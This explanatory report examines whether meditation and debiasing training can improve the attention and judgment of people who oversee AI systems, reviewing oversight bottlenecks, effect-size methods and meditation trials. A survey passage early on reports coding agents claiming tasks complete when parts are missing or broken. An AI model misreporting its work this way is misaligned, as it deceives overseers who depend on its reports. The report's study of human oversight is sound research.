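# How far training can improve human judgment, and what that means for people who oversee advanced AI

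## What must an overseer do, and what would show that training helps?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check, rate or approve what AI systems produce or do. During training, people compare a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to shape its behaviour. Auditors probe the finished model for faults, and once it is in use, the people working with it approve or refuse its actions. All of these people are overseers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the Act is vague about how deep that understanding must be.

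Psychologists have spent decades trying to improve attention and judgment through meditation, computerised brain training, courses to reduce cognitive bias, structured methods of reasoning and deliberate practice. Most of that work had nothing to do with AI. Whether any of it would make someone a better overseer depends on what the job demands and how reliable the studies behind each kind of training are.

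### One approval

A programmer gives a task to a coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes code and runs commands by itself. Midway through, the agent requests permission to run a shell command, a line of text that the computer will execute directly. The programmer approves or refuses, and later reads the finished code and decides whether to accept it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, treats these as two separate checks, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

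The permission request is the easier of the two to study, and Anthropic, which develops one such agent, has studied it. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. People guarding their own machines may do better, since the testers had no projects of their own at stake. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

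To catch the command, a tester would first have needed sustained attention, to read the fifty-first request as carefully as the first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, says in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, that an auditor watching a stream of material that is nearly all fine will struggle to stay attentive to the rare failure. Psychologists call the fall in detection over the course of a watch the vigilance decrement.

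The overseer also has to resist bias, above all automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation or to miss problems the system doesn't flag. Agents' work usually looks right. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% often had agents report a task complete when parts of it were missing or broken.

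Overseers must also be well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. They can't check everything with equal care, so they must decide which approvals can be quick and when to call in a colleague. A badly calibrated overseer skips the wrong checks. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

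None of this helps a person who cannot tell a dangerous command from a harmless one. Verification takes expertise, and AISI gives the example of judges who cannot tell whether code will run by reading it. Overseeing agents is more demanding. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), effective supervision requires a working mental model of the agent's whole run, including its written reasoning, plans, tool choices and exchanges with other software.

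Careless overseers seem to know already that agents can be dangerous. Among developers in the survey who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without thinking, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A course that only warned these developers about the dangers would tell most of them what they already know.

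### Five bottlenecks

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues give a broader list in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They argue that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want, is largely a problem about the people, whose judgments enter at every stage. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by expertise. Training could plausibly help with some of these but hardly at all with others.

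Biased judgment is the obvious candidate for training to correct. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal with the same lead author (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), lists some of the distortions: an irrelevant third option shifts people's preference between the other two, an initial number pulls later estimates towards it (anchoring), and people stop searching at the first acceptable answer. Debiasing courses target errors of this kind.

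Two careful raters may disagree about whether a reply is harmful because they hold different values. An employer can make their ratings agree more often by teaching them both the same rulebook, but this settles the dispute by instruction without improving either rater's judgment.

Attention and throughput appear together on the list but should be considered separately. Training might well help a person stay alert, but it can do much less about the amount there is to read. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), an analysis of public software projects, found that AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) often received no review. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult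 for experts to understand.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines supervisory load as *V* × *L*, where *V* is the number of items submitted and *L* is the work each one requires. If training halves *L* with no loss of accuracy, but *V* doubles every year, the load returns to its original level after twelve months. More generally, if volume grows at a continuous rate *g* and training cuts the work per item by a factor *k*, the load returns to its original level after a time ln(*k*)/*g*. The argument holds only where output can outgrow the staff. It does not apply to a hospital whose doctors check AI-assisted diagnoses, because the hospital controls its own caseload.

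Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would happen if a change went live, or what the system would have done in other circumstances. People cannot work through every consequence before they must decide, but methods that make a reviewer write down alternatives might help a little. Technical education clearly produces expertise, though it does so slowly, one field at a time, and only where the knowledge already exists.

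### Unaided and scalable oversight

In unaided oversight, people judge an AI's work using their own abilities and ordinary tools, such as a text editor or a debugger, without AI help. Scalable oversight means methods, usually involving AI assistance, for supervising systems whose work people cannot reliably judge alone. For example, one model might point out flaws in another's answer, or two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge. Some researchers call this "amplified oversight", as in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

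The phrase "scalable oversight" has changed its meaning, as two definitions quoted by Bodkin and colleagues show. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it to mean the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI systems. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it to mean the problem of supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to ...". Training overseers affects the first problem, a shortage of time, differently from the second, a shortage of ability.

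Unaided ability matters even when AI help is available, because in both examples above a person still delivers a verdict, and somebody has to notice when the assisting model is wrong. Some proposals go further and make unaided understanding a condition of continuing development. Bodkin and colleagues, for example, want AI developers to explain their own contributions to independent auditors, without using AI to form their answers, and to pause development if they fail.

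In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider improving the judges through careful selection, training and other means. They conclude that this is likely to be insufficient because human judgment is "fundamentally limited". They may well be right, but they give no figures for what selection or training achieves. The size of the shortfall matters because it determines how much AI help a plan needs and how much of that help people could still check.

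### Three meanings of "ceiling"

A ceiling is the best performance that people can reach on a task with realistic training and no AI help. This could be any of three different quantities, depending on what "people" means.

The *average ceiling* is the level an ordinary person reaches after training. It matters to a company that employs thousands of raters or relies on every user to read permission requests. The *top ceiling* is the level the best people reach, and it matters to a laboratory that needs a dozen excellent auditors and can afford to search for them. Evidence about one ceiling is weak evidence about the other. The best people may succeed at a task where typical raters do poorly, and the existence of a few excellent judges does not show that a course could produce more of them.

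The *human limit* is what no person can do, however gifted or well trained. The obstacle may be time or knowledge. A reviewer who reads 300 lines of code an hour would need over 3,000 hours, or about two years of work, to review a million lines. Bowkis and colleagues expect that methods for aligning very advanced AI may rest on arguments built on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns drawn from vast amounts of data, that people cannot follow. Hiring more reviewers helps with a shortage of time, but not with an argument that none of them can understand.

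### Testing a training claim

Suppose 100 people take a two-day course in reviewing AI-written code. They and 100 people who did not take it then each search the same material, which contains 40 planted faults. The graduates find 22 on average and the others 20, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 8. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is (22 − 20)/8 = 0.25. (Many reviews of research report *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.) If scores follow a bell curve, the average graduate does better than about 60% of the untrained. If *d* were 1, graduates would find 28 faults on average, and the average graduate would do better than 84% of the untrained.

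An effect size does not show whether performance is good enough. These graduates still miss 18 faults in 40. A small effect can also still be important. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They report this as a *d* of 0.25. Written comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience. Reviewers seem to have become less careful, although the researchers did not directly measure whether the code had improved. Their *d* also divides by the spread of individual changes, while the imaginary course's *d* divides by the spread of scores, so the two values of 0.25 measure different things. Comparisons of effect sizes across studies often hide such differences.

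The choice of comparison group can affect the measured benefit of a course more than the course itself does. An inactive control group does nothing, or waits for a later place. People tend to do better the second time they take a test, and people who have just given up two days expect to improve and may try harder. An active control group therefore spends the same two days on something equally engaging, such as a course in writing documentation. Suppose that the graduates improve by 5 faults between a first test and a second, the waiting group by 2 and the documentation group by 4. The benefit of the course is 3 faults when measured against the waiting group (a *d* of about 0.38) but 1 fault when measured against the documentation group (about 0.13), so two thirds of the apparent benefit was unrelated to what the course taught.

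Training on one task may also improve performance on others. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, such as finding the same kinds of fault in a different program. Far transfer is improvement on unlike tasks, such as judging an AI-written research report. Even near transfer needs testing. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily produce that difference. This is a correlation in self-reported behaviour, not a training result, but it suggests that care in one kind of check need not carry over to a similar one.

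Retention is whether the gain lasts. Many skills look best the day after the course. An overseer's gain has to last through months on the job, over which Yu and colleagues saw scrutiny decline, and through the last hour of a long session.

Published results can mislead even when every study is honest. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach a *d* of roughly 0.64 to count as statistically significant by the usual standard. If journals print only significant results, readers will see small studies reporting effects of 0.64 or more even where the true effect is 0.1. Analysts look for this publication bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and researchers can guard against it by registering their plans in advance. Most of the evidence on mental training comes from psychology, where, according to Bowkis and colleagues, later work corrects errors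 less effectively than in physics.

Participants' own opinion of a course is weak evidence that it worked. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up, but they had actually taken 19% longer. For the same reason, the survey itself is much better evidence of how reviewing feels than of how many faults reviewers miss.

To show that training helps, a study must therefore find a lasting gain over an active control on a task that resembles oversight. The task should have rare faults among plausible work, a reviewer who does not know when one is coming, and a reliable answer key. For difficult material, Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts judge easily and non-experts do not, so that the experts' verdicts can serve as the key. The test must also count false alarms. Anthropic's experiment nearly meets this standard in other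 respects, but Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have earned a perfect score.

Few studies of mental training will meet all these criteria, and those that fall short can give stronger evidence against training than for it. A course may be of no use to an overseer even if people who took it do better than people on a waiting list when tested the next day on tasks much like its exercises. But if a large and careful study finds no gain even under these easy conditions, there is little reason to expect one under harder conditions.

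## Does meditation improve attention?

Much of meditation is practice in paying attention, so it is an obvious candidate for training overseers. In focused-attention meditation, a person tries to keep their attention on one object, usually the sensations of breathing. Their mind soon wanders, and each time they notice this, they let go of the thought and return to the breath. In open-monitoring meditation, the person watches whatever sounds, sensations and thoughts turn up, without choosing an object or following any of them.

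Most trials study courses that mix the two. The best known is Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction (MBSR), a secular eight-week course. *No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial* (MacCoon, MacLean and colleagues, 2014) tested a version with a weekly class of two and a half hours, one seven-hour day, and 45 minutes of assigned home practice on six days a week. People learned sitting and walking meditation, yoga and the body scan, in which they move their attention slowly from one part of the body to the next. The course took about 59 hours, including the home practice that people recorded.

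The proposed explanation is that meditation trains people to notice when their attention has drifted. MacCoon and colleagues point out that people's minds wander during any long attention test, so they pass by repeatedly catching themselves and returning to the task, which is what meditators practice. If this is right, meditation should help a reviewer who misses a dangerous command because their mind has wandered, but not one who reads the command carefully and doesn't know that it is dangerous.

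### What the trials show when pooled

Several teams have pooled the randomised trials in meta-analyses, which average effect sizes across studies. The largest, *Mindfulness enhances cognitive functioning* (Zainal and Newman, 2023), covers 111 trials and 9,538 people who had never meditated. *The Effect of Mindfulness-based Programs on Cognitive Function in Adults* (Whitfield, Barnhofer and colleagues, 2021) has stricter rules and pools 45 trials. *Mindfulness as Attention Training* (Verhaeghen, 2020) covers only attention, and *The Effects of Mindfulness Meditation on Attention, Executive Control and Working Memory* (Yakobi, Smilek and Danckert, 2021) covers only healthy adults.

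| Meta-analysis | Trials | Outcome | Effect size (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zainal and Newman | 111 | Overall cognition and six narrower abilities, including sustained attention | 0.26 to 0.64 against no treatment or a waiting list; 0.19 to 0.39 against active controls |
| Whitfield and colleagues | 45 | All cognitive tests | 0.15 overall; 0.20 against inactive controls; 0.07 against active controls |
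| Whitfield and colleagues | 22 | Attention tests only | 0.12 (not statistically significant) |
| Verhaeghen | 40 | Attention tests | 0.29 |
| Yakobi and colleagues | 27 | Attention tests | 0.18 |

A fifth meta-analysis, by Cásedas and colleagues, covered executive control, meaning the ability to hold information in mind and work on it, suppress a habitual response and switch between tasks. It found a *g* of 0.34 across 13 trials, according to Whitfield and colleagues, whose own figure for executive control was 0.15.

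All of these averages are positive, but the largest are several times the smallest, partly because the reviews covered different studies. Cásedas and colleagues included everything from three 20-minute classes to a three-month retreat. Whitfield and colleagues included only group courses with a teacher in the room and at least four sessions, and excluded retreats. Yakobi and colleagues found that their review had only six studies in common with that of Cásedas and colleagues.

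A single odd trial can also change an average substantially. One study of 123 members of the armed forces compared a 72-session programme with no training and reported a *g* of 5.2 on a test of matching digits to symbols. An effect that large would put practically every trained person above every untrained one. Whitfield and colleagues obtained an overall figure of 0.23 with this study and 0.15 without it, and they were surely right to leave it out.

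The choice of outcome matters too. Whitfield and colleagues counted only performance on tests, whereas Zainal and Newman also admitted people's own reports of how well their minds were working, which are open to wishful thinking. However, the stricter choice has a cost. Many attention tests are scored as a difference between two kinds of trial, for example how much slower people respond when distracting arrows surround the target. Such scores can vary a good deal when the same person repeats the test, and this noise shrinks effect sizes. The standard formula is

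*d* (observed) = *d* (true) × √*r*,

where *r* is the test's reliability, the correlation between two sittings. If *r* is 0.5, a true effect of 0.3 will show up as about 0.21. Whitfield and colleagues class the reliability of the Attention Network Test, one of the tests in their review, as poor (below 0.5), so their figure for attention may be somewhat too low.

Whitfield and colleagues found that meditators beat people who did nothing, but not people who took a course in something else, such as health education or relaxation. This doesn't establish that the benefit comes entirely from expectation and company. The 95% confidence intervals for the two comparisons overlap (0.06 to 0.33 against inactive groups, −0.04 to 0.19 against active ones), and the type of control group did not significantly predict the size of the effect, either in their analysis or in that of Yakobi and colleagues. A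 few of the active groups also did yoga or cognitive training, which might themselves improve cognition. But the second interval suggests that, averaged over all the cognitive tests, the advantage of meditation courses over something equally engaging is unlikely to be much more than 0.2.

Zainal and Newman's higher range against active controls is harder to dismiss because it comes from more trials. They also found larger effects in studies that analysed only the people who finished than in studies that analysed everyone who started. People who don't benefit from a course are probably more likely to drop out, so counting only those who finish would overstate its effect.

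Publication bias explains less of the reported effect than one might expect. Whitfield and colleagues found no tendency for smaller trials to have larger effects, and trials registered in advance had a larger average effect than the others (0.23 against 0.09).

Three of the reviews agree that the standard eight-week courses seem to be a poor choice for improving attention. Whitfield and colleagues found an average *g* of 0.04 for unmodified MBSR and its close relative, mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, compared with 0.26 for simpler programmes consisting mostly of meditation. Zainal and Newman also found larger effects for non-standard courses, and Verhaeghen found smaller effects for courses that included yoga. This makes sense, because the standard courses were designed to relieve stress and prevent relapse into depression. But the trials compared differ in many other ways, and the estimate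 of 0.04 is so imprecise that the true value could be as high as 0.30.

### Newer trials of short courses

Recent experiments have been small and have not settled whether meditation improves attention. In *The Effect of Brief Mindfulness Meditation on Attention Networks in University Students*, Liu, Halili and colleagues (2026) gave four weeks of brief meditation to students with problematic short-video use and compared them with students who received no training. They found no significant overall effect on attention, even though this kind of comparison should favour meditation. However, they measured attention with the Attention Network Test, which is unreliable.

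Two other studies used a task in which people press a key for nearly every item but must hold back on a rare exception. *Examining the Impact of Brief Mindfulness Practice on Sustained Attention, Attentional Inhibition* (Hughes, Ball and colleagues, 2025) assigned 117 people to a brief meditation or another activity, and the meditators then responded faster. In *Four weeks of meditation training improves sustained attention in community-dwelling older adults*, a pilot trial from 2024, the trained group became more accurate, but slower responders were also more accurate across all participants. The researchers could not rule out that training had simply made people more cautious.

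For an overseer, gains in speed and gains in accuracy are very different results. Someone who approves requests faster is not necessarily a better reviewer, and someone who catches more faults only by slowing down uses more time, which is already short. A trial has to report both speed and accuracy to show that attention improved.

### The Shamatha Project

Perhaps people need far more than 59 hours of practice to improve their attention. The main evidence for this comes from the Shamatha Project, named after Buddhist practices for developing calm, steady attention. Clifford Saron of the University of California, Davis, led the research, and the Buddhist teacher B. Alan Wallace led the training. According to a 2025 review, *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, it was among the first comprehensive scientific studies of intensive meditation.

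Sixty experienced meditators aged 22 to 69 took part. The researchers randomly assigned 30 of them to a three-month retreat that began in 2007 in the Colorado mountains, and the other 30 to a waiting list. The waiting group lived at home and travelled to the retreat centre only to take the tests. About three months after the first retreat ended, they went on their own retreat. MacLean, Ferrer and colleagues (2010) report in *Intensive meditation training improves perceptual discrimination and sustained attention* that participants trained for about five hours a day. Over three months that is roughly 450 hours, between seven and eight times as much as an MBSR course.

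The main attention test was deliberately dull. For 32 minutes, single vertical lines flashed on a screen, about one every two seconds. Nine in ten were long, and participants pressed a key whenever they saw a short one. Beforehand, a computer adjusted the length of the short line until each person could just tell it from the long one, which measured how fine a difference they could see. The test itself measured how much their detection of short lines declined over time, known as the vigilance decrement.

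During the first retreat, the meditators learned to see finer differences, and the people on the waiting list did not. But the meditators' performance still declined over the half hour, as it had before. The researchers suspected this was because they had reset the short line's length at every assessment, so anyone who had improved faced a harder test. For the second retreat, they kept each person's line at its original length. This time people detected more of the short lines, and their performance declined less over the half hour. MacLean and colleagues infer that telling the lines apart had become easier, which left people more effort for staying attentive.

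The second retreat provides weaker evidence than the first. Nobody was left on a waiting list to serve as a comparison group, and the retreatants had already taken the tests three times as controls, so practice at the tests could account for some of their improvement.

The first retreat also has problems. As MacCoon and colleagues note, participants already knew which group they were in when they took the first test, which may have affected how hard they tried. The researchers also compared three months of quiet in the mountains with three months of ordinary life, and rest, regular sleep and freedom from work could all improve attention without any meditation.

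People also improved on a companion test, in which they pressed for every long line and held back on the short ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their accuracy rose by about 0.07 over the first retreat and 0.04 over the second. Before the second retreat, accuracy fell by about 0.008 with every four minutes of the task. By the end of that retreat, it fell about half as fast. The rate of decline did not change over the first retreat.

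The researchers repeated this test about six months, eighteen months and seven years later. The data show that the first group kept more than half of its gain in accuracy for at least four years and the second group for about two. After that, the data for each group were too uncertain to tell. UC Davis' announcement, *7-Year Follow-Up Shows Lasting Cognitive Gains From Meditation*, states that the gains lasted for up to seven years, but the researchers could extend the claim that far only by combining the groups. People's reaction times had also become steadier during the retreats, though that benefit faded soon afterwards.

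The participants also kept meditating after the retreat. Among the 40 who reported their practice, the median over the seven years was about 1,900 hours, and 85% had gone on at least one more retreat. The researchers did not follow a comparable group of people who had never been on the retreat. So nobody knows which effects of three months of training would last in someone who then went back to a normal job and gave up meditation. Despite all their further practice, the participants on average got no better. If daily meditation helped, it did so by preserving the gains from the retreat.

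### Does intensive practice do what short courses cannot?

MacCoon and colleagues ran what looks like the ideal companion study at about the same time. They gave nearly the same line-detection test to 63 people who had never meditated, then assigned about half of them to MBSR. The rest took a course in exercise, nutrition and listening to music that was just as long and had as much homework. After the courses, the two groups did not differ in how much their detection had improved.

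The Shamatha study found benefits after 450 hours of training and this one found none after 59, but the hours may not explain the difference, because the studies differed in much else. The Shamatha study trained experienced meditators almost entirely in concentration and compared them with a waiting list. MacCoon and colleagues taught beginners a mixture that included yoga and compared them with a demanding active control. They also analysed only 54 people. A simple comparison of groups that small will reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 or more. Measuring the same people repeatedly improves on that, but the trial could still easily have missed the benefit of 0.2 that the meta-analyses suggest.

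Other evidence on dose is mixed. Verhaeghen found larger effects in trials with more sessions. Yakobi and colleagues did too, but they found no effect of total hours, and Whitfield and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of sessions. The result hardest to reconcile with larger doses helping more is Verhaeghen's comparison of long-term meditators with people who had never meditated. The gap in attention was 0.32, hardly more than the 0.29 he found for training courses. If anything, self-selection should inflate that gap, because people who find it easy to sit still and concentrate are more likely to keep meditating for years.

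Random assignment removes this kind of bias from the Shamatha Project's comparison between groups, but the participants were still not typical, since all 60 already meditated and were willing to give up three months to meditate more. An employer could not assume that software reviewers who were required to meditate would respond the same way or stay in the program.

Studies of shorter retreats give some support. *Executive control and felt concentrative engagement following intensive meditation training* (Zanesco, King and colleagues, 2013) studied a one-month retreat and again found better accuracy and a shallower decline over the task. *A week-long meditation retreat decouples behavioral measures* (Elliott, Wallace and Giesbrecht, 2014) dealt with self-selection by randomly assigning people on the same one-week retreat to be tested either before or after it. The retreat weakened the link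 between alertness and the control of distraction, a link that earlier work had associated with more processing of irrelevant material. Neither study separates the effects of meditation from those of being on retreat.

Intensive practice may well do more for attention than a short course, but no trial has tested this properly. A proper trial would randomly assign beginners to months of meditation or to an equally long and restful retreat without it.

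Meditation may improve some kinds of attention more than others. *The Mindfulness Internal Attention (MIA) Framework* (2026), a review in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, describes more than two decades of findings as "surprisingly mixed". It proposes that training mainly improves internal attention, which handles thoughts and memories, and the later stages of processing external information, which draw on the same resources. On this theory, training does not improve the early stages, such as picking up what appears on a screen, which would explain the weak results on simple detection tests. The theory is harder to reconcile with the Shamatha meditators' improvement at seeing small differences between lines, unless months of practice have effects that weeks do not. If the theory is right, an overseer might get better at holding a long argument in mind without getting better at spotting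 an odd character in a long document.

### Soldiers, and other people with demanding jobs

Laboratory tests differ greatly from real work, so trials in real jobs are especially important. The armed forces have been among the keenest to run them. *Mindfulness Training in Military Settings*, a 2025 review, cites a report from the research organisation RAND that found small overall effects from mindfulness training and rated the strength of the evidence on attention as moderate, based on 23 studies. The review also reports better marksmanship among service members who had trained in mindfulness, and benefits for civilians in driving, workplace safety and academic achievement. It describes these as far transfer, meaning improvement in activities very different from the training itself, which involves sitting quietly with closed eyes.

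Marksmanship is a less convincing example than it looks, because shooting well depends on steady breathing and a calm body, which a course built around watching the breath may train fairly directly. The two military trials that Whitfield and colleagues collected are also weak in design, since both assigned people in groups instead of individually and compared training with no training. One of them produced the figure of 5.2, which looks impossible.

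Soldiers and drivers resemble overseers in one way, because their lapses can have serious consequences. But none of these tasks involves reading plausible work and deciding whether it is sound. Meditation might improve a driver's reactions without improving a code reviewer's judgment.

### Unwanted effects

Meditation can harm some people. Some report anxiety, low mood, disturbed sleep or a feeling of unreality, and for a few of them these problems continue after they stop meditating. Attention trials are a poor guide to how common this is. They mainly measure test scores, and 44 of the 56 studies that Whitfield and colleagues reviewed did not follow participants beyond the end of the course, so they would have missed any harm that appeared or persisted later. Researchers also tend to screen their volunteers. MacCoon and colleagues, for instance, required good general health.

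Only four people dropped out of that trial, one from the meditation course and three from the other, and they seem to have left for ordinary reasons. This is mildly reassuring about an eight-week course for healthy volunteers, but we can't infer much from it about three months of near-daylong practice, or about staff whose employer expects them to attend. An organisation that offered meditation to its reviewers would have to make it voluntary, which would limit how much meditation could improve the whole team's performance.

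### How large a gain, and for whom?

The best estimate is that a meditation course lasting several weeks improves a healthy working-age adult's scores on attention tests by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The gain could be as high as 0.3 if the meta-analyses with larger estimates are right, or close to zero compared with another engaging course. On the imaginary test with 40 planted faults, where scores had a standard deviation of 8, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations would mean finding about one more fault. This assumes that the whole gain carries over from laboratory tests to reviewing, which no one has shown. Spending the same 60 hours learning about the faults themselves might well help more.

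Other groups may gain more. In Whitfield and colleagues' analysis, people over 60 improved by 0.21 across all cognitive tests and younger adults by 0.11, though the difference could be due to chance. Zainal and Newman found larger effects in people with marked psychiatric symptoms than in healthy people. *Efficacy of mindfulness-based interventions for children and adolescents*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, gives an effect of 0.44 on attention tests for children and adolescents with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. That estimate comes from five studies whose results varied widely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01, almost no effect, to 0.87. A reviewer who is unusually distracted or distressed may therefore gain more than a calm colleague.

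Experienced meditators who went on months-long retreats and kept practising afterwards showed the largest and longest-lasting improvements. This is relevant to the top ceiling, because a laboratory might find some exceptional auditors among such people, but it is barely relevant to the average ceiling.

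## Does meditation make people less biased or better at knowing their own minds?

Meditation teachers usually treat attention as a means to an end. They say that someone who watches their own mind for long enough learns to notice anger, fear or fondness for an idea as it arises, before acting on it. Jon Kabat-Zinn, who created MBSR, says "the practice involves suspending judgment and just watching whatever comes up" (quoted in Wilson, Mickes and colleagues, 2015, *Increased False-Memory Susceptibility Following Mindfulness Meditation*). Early Buddhist discourses list opinions among the things people cling to, and the Zen teacher Thich Nhat Hanh asked members of his order not to bind themselves to any doctrine, even a Buddhist one.

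If meditation helps people notice their own mental states, it would help overseers. A reviewer who noticed that they were tired of refusing requests, or that they liked an answer because it agreed with them, could stop and look again. But some biases, such as anchoring on an initial number, may not come with a feeling that a person could notice.

Psychologists have also proposed ways that meditation could reduce bias. Williams and Polito (2022), in *Meditation in the Workplace*, start from the theory that people think in two ways, one quick and habitual, the other slow and deliberate, and that quick thinking produces more bias. Meditation might encourage slow thinking by directing people to what is actually in front of them, or by increasing their attention and working memory. The second route looks unpromising because meditation courses seem to improve attention only a little.

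A few people already offer contemplative training to AI developers. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist centre in Vermont, had hosted retreats for them. No published study appears to have tested whether meditation makes people better at overseeing AI, so this section relies on tests of how it affects judgment and self-knowledge in general.

### Sunk costs

The best-known experiments concern the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because of the time, money or effort already spent on it. Someone who has spent four hours trying to get a coding agent to solve a problem may accept a poor result because starting again would feel like wasting those hours. The time is gone either way, so it should not affect the decision.

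In *Debiasing the Mind through Meditation*, Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade (2014) found that people who scored higher on a mindfulness questionnaire were better at resisting the sunk-cost bias. They then ran three experiments. In the first, students listened to a 15-minute recording that either guided them through meditation or repeatedly told them to think about whatever came to mind. They then decided what to do in a hypothetical case. Of the meditators, 78% resisted the bias, compared with 44% of the others. The effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.75, 0.49 and 0.67.

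Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, said that concentrating on breathing for a few minutes could save money for everyone from car buyers to the heads of billion-dollar companies. These effects should have made people suspicious, because they are several times larger than the gain in attention from a whole course of meditation. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that letting the mind wander might have made the comparison group more biased than usual, and that the test always came straight after the recording.

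Williams and Polito tried to reproduce the result twice. First, 47 office workers in Sydney listened to a ten-minute meditation and a ten-minute talk about the English countryside, at least a week apart and in random order. After meditating, 38% resisted the bias, compared with 43% after the talk. In the second experiment, 119 students heard one of the two recordings, then answered two sunk-cost questions. On average, the meditators resisted the bias on 0.59 of the two questions and the others on 0.55, a *d* of about 0.06. With roughly 60 people in each group, this experiment had about a three in four chance of detecting even the smallest of the original effects. Scores on a mindfulness questionnaire were unrelated to resistance in both experiments, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.04.

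Williams and Polito suggest two explanations for the difference. Their meditation was five minutes shorter, and they compared it with a talk instead of with mind-wandering. Neither explanation should reassure an employer. If the effect disappears when the recording is five minutes shorter, it is too fragile to rely on. If the choice of comparison explains the difference, the original experiments may have shown mainly that mind-wandering makes people's judgment worse.

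The same experiments also failed to reproduce Lueke and Gibson's earlier finding that people showed less bias against old people after a ten-minute meditation. Both studies used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can. The test measures how much slower they are when "old" shares a key with "good" than when it shares one with "bad". Williams and Polito used the same meditation recordings and asked the original researchers for advice, but found no significant difference among either workers or students.

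In both experiments, people reported feeling more mindful after the meditation and said they were more inclined to help their colleagues. But the meditation did not change how they did on the tests of bias.

Even a successful replication would not show whether people had become less prone to sunk costs or just readier to quit any unpromising project. To separate the two, researchers need to ask some people about the same project with nothing yet invested. Only a smaller gap between answers to the two versions would show that past costs had lost some of their influence. For comparison, Bishop, Feltz and Conway report in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* that students who learned an explicit rule against honouring sunk costs improved by more than 0.80 and kept the gain for at least 16 months.

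### Noticing new things

In a second line of research, the psychologist Ellen Langer uses "mindfulness" to mean an openness to new information, which she believes people can achieve almost instantly and without meditating. In 2021 Maymin and Langer gave 109 people 22 questions that tend to produce biased answers. They reported that people who had first done a short exercise, mainly listing three new things in their surroundings, did better on 19 of the 22.

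In *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*, Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in Maymin and Langer's analysis, which counted how often the mindful group scored higher and treated each group's score as exact. With about 35 people in a group, one group can score higher on a question by chance. Because the same people answered every question, a group that happened to include a few good reasoners could score higher on many of them. Thiedmann and colleagues reanalysed the data with standard tests and found no difference between the groups. They also ran two preregistered trials, with 591 and 335 people, and again found no benefit.

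We can learn little about meditation from this, but other researchers have often cited the 2021 study as evidence that mindfulness in general reduces bias. Thiedmann and colleagues list several studies in which brief meditation reduced other biases, such as the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, but given the sunk-cost results, it would be unwise to rely on those studies until someone has repeated them.

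### What fifteen minutes can show

A recording like Hafenbrack's puts people in a temporary state, and researchers test them during that state, so the results don't show whether meditation changes a lasting trait. To find out, researchers would have to test people after weeks or months of practice, on a day when they had not meditated.

Some studies use questionnaires that ask people how mindful they usually are. *Calm and smart?*, a review of meditation and decision making, describes a study of 309 students in which those with higher scores had less severe gambling problems and made more adaptive decisions. But people who have never meditated also vary in mindfulness, so these correlations do not show what meditation practice would do. For example, impulsive people may gamble more and also describe themselves as less mindful.

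### Knowing one's own mind

The self-knowledge an overseer needs most is knowing when their own judgment is likely to be wrong. Psychologists call this metacognitive accuracy and measure it by asking people how confident they are in each answer, then checking whether they are more confident when they are right.

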